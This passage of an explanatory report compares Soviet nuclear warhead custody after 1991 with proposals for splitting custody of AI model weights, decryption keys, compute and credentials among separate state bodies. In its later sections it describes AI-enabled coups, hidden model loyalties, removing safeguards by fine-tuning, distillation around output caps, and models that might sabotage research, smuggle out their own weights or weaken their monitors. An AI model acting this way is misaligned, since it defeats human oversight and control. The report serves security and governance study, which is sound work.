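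Gorbachev gave his briefcase to Yeltsin when he resigned on 25 December. The other two stayed with Shaposhnikov, now commander of the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics, and with his chief of staff. Time reported in 1992 that Yeltsin's briefcase worked only together with Shaposhnikov's. On nuclear matters Shaposhnikov answered to the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan together, but Sokov says that in practice he answered to nobody. Yeltsin was to consult the other three leaders on a special telephone before any launch. Stanislav Shushkevich, the leader of Belarus, recalled that the four used it once, as a test. The other three had no means of preventing a launch.

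The custodians in the republics still took their orders from the 12th Main Directorate in Moscow. Sokov describes how that changed in Ukraine. In February 1992 about half the officers of the heavy bomber division at Uzin took an oath to Ukraine, and its commander later said he had refused an order to fly the bombers to Russia. On 5 April President Leonid Kravchuk put all the strategic forces in Ukraine under his defence minister's administrative command, and by the end of the month their officers had taken the oath too. In May, two of the units that stored nuclear weapons at air bases also took it.

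These custodians lived in Ukraine, their depots now stood in a country with its own army, and the state to which they had sworn their first oath no longer existed. Nobody had overpowered or deceived them, and no written order was missing. By early summer Ukraine, whose government had promised to have no nuclear weapons, had the bombers and physical possession of some of their weapons, so the bombers and those weapons were no longer under separate control. The remaining storage units held out longer, the last until 1993.

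Moscow had ways to limit use of the weapons that did not depend on the loyalty of the people at the depots. It kept control of the codes that armed them, although rumours persisted that Ukrainian specialists were working on the codes. The 12th Main Directorate had also ordered the targeting data removed from the warheads of air-launched cruise missiles before the units changed allegiance. In January 1992, Yeltsin told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Russia was considering quietly disabling missiles in the other three republics by having technicians swap a minor part during routine maintenance.

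The shorter-range weapons were easier to remove, and both governments wanted some say in how it was done. Kravchuk stopped the withdrawal on 23 February, complaining that Russia had not let Ukraine watch the weapons being destroyed. In March the two governments agreed that their representatives would check every warhead's serial number against the directorate's logs in Moscow. The last of these weapons left Ukraine in May.

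Withdrawals from the other republics, and those from Ukraine before the agreement, had poorer paperwork. In 1997 Lebed, who had briefly been secretary of Russia's Security Council, caused international alarm when he said his staff could find only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices. The official who had led the search announced in 2004 that the records and the weapons matched. Sokov accepts this and thinks the missing devices had gone to whichever depot was available without anyone updating the records. He is less comfortable with the delay, because as far as he can tell, nobody tried to match the records to the weapons until Lebed ordered it in 1996.

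In Belarus and Kazakhstan the custodians stayed under Moscow's full control. While those in Belarus were still reporting to the 12th Main Directorate, the Belarusian defence minister asked the West for compensation and security guarantees in return for giving the weapons up, and Shushkevich told his commanders in April 1992 that he felt safer knowing there were nuclear weapons behind him.

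## Could a state split custody of its AI systems in the same way?

A state could split custody of a few dangerous, rarely used models by encrypting each one and giving the file, the key and the power to approve a run to three different bodies. It can't lock up the AI that its officials use every day, so it would have to divide control over that AI's permissions instead. Security researchers have proposed most of the parts for both arrangements. They mostly write about theft, sabotage and malfunction, and the comparisons with Soviet warheads are this report's own. The American military's arrangements are the best documented, and nothing published about them suggests that custody is divided among separate government bodies.

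The case for splitting custody of AI systems is that AI could reduce the number of people needed for a coup. The plotters of August 1991 depended on the cooperation of guards, telephone staff and duty officers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, because AI systems could do work for which a plotter now needs soldiers and officials. It warns of AI systems that are personally loyal to a leader, loyalties that developers have secretly built into a model, and a few people having sole access to abilities such as hacking and weapons design. Split custody mainly helps with sole access. Guarding a model's files would not remove a loyalty hidden in the model, or restrict AI systems that a ministry is already using.

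### What would play the warhead?

The obvious thing to place in separate custody is a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by specialists from RAND, the security company Irregular and elsewhere, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who gets the weights gets what that money paid for. Developers also build many of a model's safeguards into the weights, but researchers have removed such safeguards with a little further training while keeping the model's abilities. Like a Soviet warhead from the years before blocking devices, stolen weights therefore contain nothing that would stop a new owner for long.

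Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the problem in 2024 for RAND, an American research institute. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by one co-author's company, Irregular, they identified 38 distinct methods of attack and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. They also defined five levels of security. Much of the work since then concerns the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), which describes defences that could plausibly defeat the most capable states.

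Even perfect custody of the weights would not protect the knowledge used to create them. In a later report, RAND researchers examined how to protect the techniques and design know-how that go into models. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and is far harder to contain. The Soviet depots had the same limit, since guarding the warheads did not secure what the designers at Sarov knew.

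Encryption makes the weights useless to anyone without the key. An encrypted model is more like an early American bomb without its removable nuclear component than a complete warhead. Civilians kept that component after the military had begun to store the rest of the bomb. A key is small enough to fit in a tamper-resistant device in a safe, and its owner can divide it mathematically among several holders.

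Computing power corresponds to the missile or the aircraft. It is physical, expensive and hard to hide in large amounts, and model weights do nothing without it. But the chips that run a dangerous model also run harmless ones, so a ministry will have plenty of them for other reasons. It is also unclear how many chips are enough to worry about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether inspectors should monitor data centres with more than the equivalent of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but says the question can't be settled for now.

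The last candidate is the credentials, meaning the passwords, certificates and accounts that let an AI act on weapons, police or payment systems. Without them, a model can advise a general but cannot send an order in the general's name, so credentials resemble the release of a warhead more than the warhead itself. Governments usually apply the term "insider" to employees and contractors, but *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends it to AI models because they now have authorised access to classified networks and sensitive data.

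| Part of an AI system | Closest nuclear counterpart | What its holder could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Bomb without its nuclear component | Delete the file or refuse to hand it over |
| Decryption key | The nuclear component | Block every run |
| Computing power | Missile, aircraft or gun | Run any other model it can get |
| Credentials | Release | Act on the connected system, with or without AI |

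For a model that is dangerous in itself, such as one that can break into power stations, the weights and the key matter most. A model that drafts police orders is dangerous mainly because of the systems it can reach, so a state would do better to divide the credentials for those systems.

### Three custodians for one model

In a hypothetical example, a state has a model that can break into computer networks well enough to shut down an electricity grid. The armed forces expect to need it once or twice a year. A data centre agency keeps the encrypted weights and the computers that run them. An office under a different ministry holds the decryption key. A panel of judges and legislators decides whether the model may run.

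The military's cyber command applies in writing, naming the target, the purpose and the hours it wants. If the panel agrees, it signs the application electronically. The key office checks the signature, then checks the data centre. The data centre's computers send a hash of the weights, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if any part of the file changes, and the office compares it with the hash of the authorised model. The chips also send a signed statement of the software they are running, a procedure called attestation. If everything matches, the office sends the key directly to a protected area of the chips, which erase it when the approved hours end.

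Several of these steps come from published proposals. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that several parties authorise a model before anyone puts it into service, and that someone independent check the running model against the authorised version. These measures are meant to stop an attacker from swapping the weights for a poisoned copy. The check can show only that the running model is the one the parties authorised, so it would miss tampering by a disloyal developer during training. Auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out such tampering.

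In this design, two of the three bodies could misuse the model without the third. The data centre has the weights and the computers, and the key office has the key, so together they can run the model without the panel's approval. The panel's signature is a rule that the key office follows, much as Soviet custodians followed the rule about written orders. The panel has a real veto only if it holds part of the key.

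A key is a long string of zeros and ones, and splitting it is simple. The key office keeps a random string of the same length, and the panel keeps a second string, chosen so that combining the two digit by digit gives the key. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key. More elaborate schemes give shares to *n* bodies so that any *t* of them can rebuild the key. Misuse requires *t* dishonest holders, and *n* − *t* + 1 holders can block a run by refusing or by losing their shares.

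| Arrangement | Bodies that must collude to misuse the model | Bodies that can block a lawful run |
|---|---|---|
| One agency has everything | 1 | That agency |
| Three bodies, and the panel only signs | 2 | Any one of them |
| Three bodies, with the key split between office and panel | 3 | Any one of them |
| Data centre, plus five key holders of whom any three suffice | 4 | The data centre, or any three key holders |
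| Any of these, after the data centre has copied the decrypted weights | 1 | As before |

The last row undermines the others because, if the data centre can copy the weights while they are decrypted, it can use the model alone after the first lawful run.

The number of separate bodies can also be misleading, because a plotter has to win over people. If each of the three bodies needs two officials to act, an outsider would have to win over six. If each body's chief can order both officials to comply, the outsider would need only the three chiefs. If one president appoints all three chiefs and can dismiss them, the president alone may be enough. In August 1991, the cooperation of three officials was enough, and two of them came from the same ministry.

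Far fewer people would have to collude to misuse a system held by a single agency. Two officials could do it under a two-person rule, or the director could do it alone. The most detailed proposal for guarding weights has this weakness. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, would require two authorised people for operations on the most sensitive models and two people present at all times in the hardened rooms. The task force suggests enforcing the rule with split keys or an approval process that needs several parties. But one company would employ all these people, and its own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the building. The standard is designed to stop foreign states that bribe, plant or hack an insider. It would do that better than a company's ordinary security, but it would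 do little against the company's own leadership, just as the 12th Main Directorate could restrain colonels better than a defence minister.

Approving a run also does not control what happens during it. A custodian who releases a warhead for a particular missile knows roughly what it will do, but a model that the panel has cleared for an attack on a foreign grid could be used in the same hours to look for weaknesses in the opposition's telephones. Somebody outside the cyber command would therefore have to see the requests as well as the application, or the approved software would have to reject requests outside its scope. In this example only the panel learns the purpose of the run, because the key office sees just a valid signature and technicians at the data centre see just that the computers are busy.

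### Copies

A depot commander could discover a missing warhead by counting the stock. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original file in place and may leave no record of access, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. A state therefore has to prevent the copying.

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored or sent over a network, but the computer must decrypt them to run the model, and anybody who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by running the model in an isolated part of the chip that the machine's owner cannot inspect. Large cloud providers and chip makers already sell such features. Gekker and colleagues point out that a company could use them to run its model on hardware it does not own, including a customer's servers, without handing over the weights. The data centre in the three-body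 example needs this protection because it must run the model without being able to copy it.

Present-day chips protect the weights imperfectly. Confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. Some chip makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks, and an agency that owns the building has as much time as it wants to attempt one. Gekker and colleagues propose a dedicated device, the secure weight module, that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. It would accept requests and return answers, but have no command for reading out the weights. They think it is probably several years from production, and firms in the field estimate that tamper resistance good enough to stop a state will take between 18 months and four years to develop. Irregular, which employs some of these authors, sells security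 assessments to AI companies and governments, and the paper discloses that the company could profit if people adopt the recommendations.

Thiergart and colleagues add a cruder safeguard. They would keep the weights in an enclave in a single building and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying them all through a link capped at a million bits a second would take about 93 days. The same link could carry roughly 30,000 words or word-fragments a second, enough for a few thousand people to use the model at once. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, provided that the model is much larger than the answers it sends out. People would have to carry bigger transfers on encrypted disks, an arrangement similar to the Soviet convoy.

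An adversary who can question a model often enough can get round this by training another model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. A module could return less detailed answers, hide the model's reasoning and check for suspicious patterns of questions, but Gekker and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved for many uses.

Another approach is to keep the weights from existing in usable form outside approved machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips would encrypt the weights during training and the laboratory could deploy or transfer the model only after an outside body granted a key. The laboratory that trained the model could still run it in-house for harmful purposes. That is the hardest case for split custody, because a custodian with both the model and the computers needs nothing from anybody else. The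 paper proposes restricting dangerous training itself, for example by capping the computing a developer may use. In the invented state, the company or ministry that trained the hacking model would have to give up its copy when the custodians took over, and the custodians would have no certain way to check that it had.

Researchers differ over how soon good custody is possible, partly because they want to protect different activities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that only run finished models, with fixed software, little connection to the outside and equipment that passes data in only one direction. RAND's researchers say a state could build these today with proven technology. They recommend them for national security and emergency response, though the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. The SL5 task force also wants to protect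 training and research, which need far more data traffic and constant software changes, and it aims for 2028 or 2029.

A state would probably want to keep its hacking model in the kind of building RAND describes, but it would still have to decide who holds the keys. In confidential computing, the company that makes the chips holds them by default. In the invented state, this would make the chip maker a fourth custodian, even though nobody had appointed it. Gekker and colleagues think a different arrangement may be necessary and that somebody must settle it early, because it affects policy as well as engineering.

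### Who holds the models now

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to warfighting, and those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the military's classified networks. All four agreements provide for the company and the military to share information with each other.

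Two of the companies have given nearly opposite descriptions of who controls a model after delivery. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". Anthropic was defending itself against the charge that it interfered in military operations, so it had a reason to stress how little it could do. But if its description is right, the Pentagon had custody, much as a missile crew did once it had taken over an armed missile, and Anthropic could restrict how the technology was used only through the contract.

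OpenAI says it kept more control. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's current name for itself, describes a cloud-only deployment. OpenAI runs the safety software, can update the filters that look for forbidden uses, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved. It ruled out use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and certain high-stakes automated decisions. Two days after the first announcement, it added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

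This is the nearest thing to split custody in present practice. The supplier runs part of the system, the military decides what to ask of it, and each can stop the other. However, this account comes from OpenAI, which published it to defend a disputed deal. The contract allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and a government has considerable influence over what is lawful. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. The two sides may also have wanted different things from the software. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A Soviet base chief could refuse an irregular order in 1975 because a rule backed him, and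 a customer that wants few refusals is asking for such a rule to apply as seldom as possible.

Anthropic's experience shows the limits of a supplier's refusal. The company wanted its contract to restrict uses associated with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated it a supply chain risk. By September 2026 the military had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Later that month, a US appeals court upheld the designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges were divided, but the majority accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's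 Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

Michael told Vincent that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading supplier changes so often. Using several suppliers is a sensible way to buy software, but it weakens each supplier's ability to restrain the ministry. A ministry with three interchangeable models can drop the company that objects, as if a Soviet general refused warheads at one depot could get them from the next. A veto would restrain the ministry only if the other suppliers had to honour it, or if it belonged to a body that the ministry could not replace.

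Under the agreements, company engineers also work closely with the military. This helps both sides build something useful, but it has the same drawback as the closeness that Soviet political officers encouraged between custodians and launch crews.

### Everyday use and the price of delay

A Soviet bomb could stay in a bunker for years because nobody needed it for ordinary work, but officials want AI for ordinary work all the time, and no panel could keep up with approving every use. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported on 31 August that the Pentagon had added two more companies' chatbots to GenAI.mil, its internal AI service. One American official said in September that staff had to run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office.

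A state can divide the credentials for these systems and leave the model available to everyone. A police AI might be able to send up to fifty officers somewhere on its own but need a code from a prosecutor's office to send more. A treasury AI might pay routine bills but have no access to the account that funds the army. In a survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked detailed permission systems for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software) third among all AI security priorities, behind a national deterrence strategy and sharing information about incidents.

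Restricting credentials makes AI systems less useful, and users notice at once. Another official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no connection to other software, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let staff build agents. The official said they could get as much done in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, as in four hours on government systems. Such complaints create pressure to give AI more access, and the official expected the department to do so.

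Many small permissions can also add up to a large one. Thiergart and colleagues describe this problem in chips, where an attacker may be able to steal data by combining operations that are each authorised. A plotter could likewise move 1,000 police officers with twenty orders of fifty, so the prosecutor's office would need to see the running total of officers moved. An AI system that is good at hacking might not need to ask for credentials at all, so it belongs with the rarely used models, under locked weights, even if it would also be useful for daily work.

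Delay matters most for the locked models. Soviet planners reduced it in Czechoslovakia by moving the depots forward. It is easier to reduce with AI, because a state can install the encrypted weights next to the computers long before a crisis and send the key in less than a second. Nearly all the remaining delay comes from people deciding, but even that may be too long if an attacker is already inside the hospitals' networks. Under the American government standard that the SL5 draft adapts, organisations should weigh this risk before they require two approvals for actions that public safety may need immediately.

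The panel could approve defensive uses in advance and require a new decision for anything that attacks another network. But a plotter could then describe an attack as defence, and the key office would have to tell the difference under pressure. A state could also allow an emergency run on two of the three shares, with a compulsory review the next day. That would give a plotter a reason to declare an emergency, since only two bodies would have to collude instead of three.

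Updates cause a slower kind of delay. A warhead could stay in service for years with maintenance. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that organisations trying out AI models in 2024 often updated them every week or month. The paper deals with models that give near-random answers without an access key. Adapting such a model to a new task often breaks the lock, so the owner has to lock and distribute it again. The paper proposes a way to avoid this, but a human panel would still have to review each changed model. A delay of a few months may be acceptable for a hacking model, but a ministry whose technology chief talks about the leading supplier changing every month would find it hard to accept for anything else.

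### The custodian as a power

A depot commander had warheads but no aircraft to deliver them, so he could not carry out a strike alone. A body that holds an unencrypted model and the computers to run it needs nothing else, and it can use the model secretly for months on tasks that cause no visible destruction. Giving custody to a new agency could therefore create the danger that the state wanted to avoid. The state can prevent this by ensuring that what each custodian holds is useless by itself. The three-body design does this as long as the chips protect the decrypted weights. A stricter version would keep the encrypted disks in a separate vault, so that the agency with the computers had no weights between runs.

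The holders of the key have a different power, which is to refuse, and in a crisis a refusal may be very valuable. A panel member could sell a vote, or a key office could demand a larger budget. Requiring any three of five holders makes blackmail harder because no single holder can block a run, but a plotter then needs only three holders instead of all five. Rotating the officials is another protection, which the American standard recommends for people who share dual authorisation, to make collusion less likely.

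Custodians also need to be watched by people who have no interest in taking over their job. Gekker and colleagues suggest a possible model for checking AI companies: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two of its own inspectors full-time at every operating reactor. Inspectors at the invented data centre could report on who entered the building and which software ran, but without keys they could not run the model themselves. The Soviet special departments had a similar role at the warhead stores. During the 1976 inspection in Belarus, however, a general cut the KGB officer off from Moscow, which suggests that inspectors need their own way of raising the alarm.

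### Automated guards

As AI systems handle more requests, AI will have to do more of the monitoring, because people cannot read millions of them. A Soviet guard might be drunk, bribed or frightened, but the guard and the warhead were unlikely to fail for the same reason. An AI monitor and the AI it watches could, because they may share training data, methods and mistakes.

The AI may also work against its guards. Thiergart and colleagues count models that might sabotage research or smuggle out their own weights as a distinct kind of insider threat. In a survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked the most cost-effective security priorities and put working out how AI systems could attack their host computers fifth. For custody, an AI's access matters more than its motive, because an AI that can change its monitor's settings can weaken the monitor, much as a missile crew could have defeated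 a depot's locks if it had been able to change them.

Monitors from a different supplier would help. The SL5 draft applies that principle to links between buildings, calling for two encryption devices from different manufacturers so that one flaw does not defeat both. The same government guidance warns that variety complicates a system and can lead to setup errors. Two companies' models may also share faults if the companies trained them similarly. The Pentagon now has models from several suppliers and could use one to check another, but Michael described the variety as a way to keep up with the best model.

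A better rule would deny the monitored AI any access to its guards' settings and, at the most important points, rely on safeguards that do not interpret instructions, such as the cap on outgoing data or a key share on a device that a person has to fetch from a safe. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft includes no measures specifically against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, although it expects defences against spies to overlap with them. Under this rule, AI in the invented state could read the logs, but a person at the key office and one on the panel would still release the key by hand. With one or two runs a year, they would have time to read the application first.
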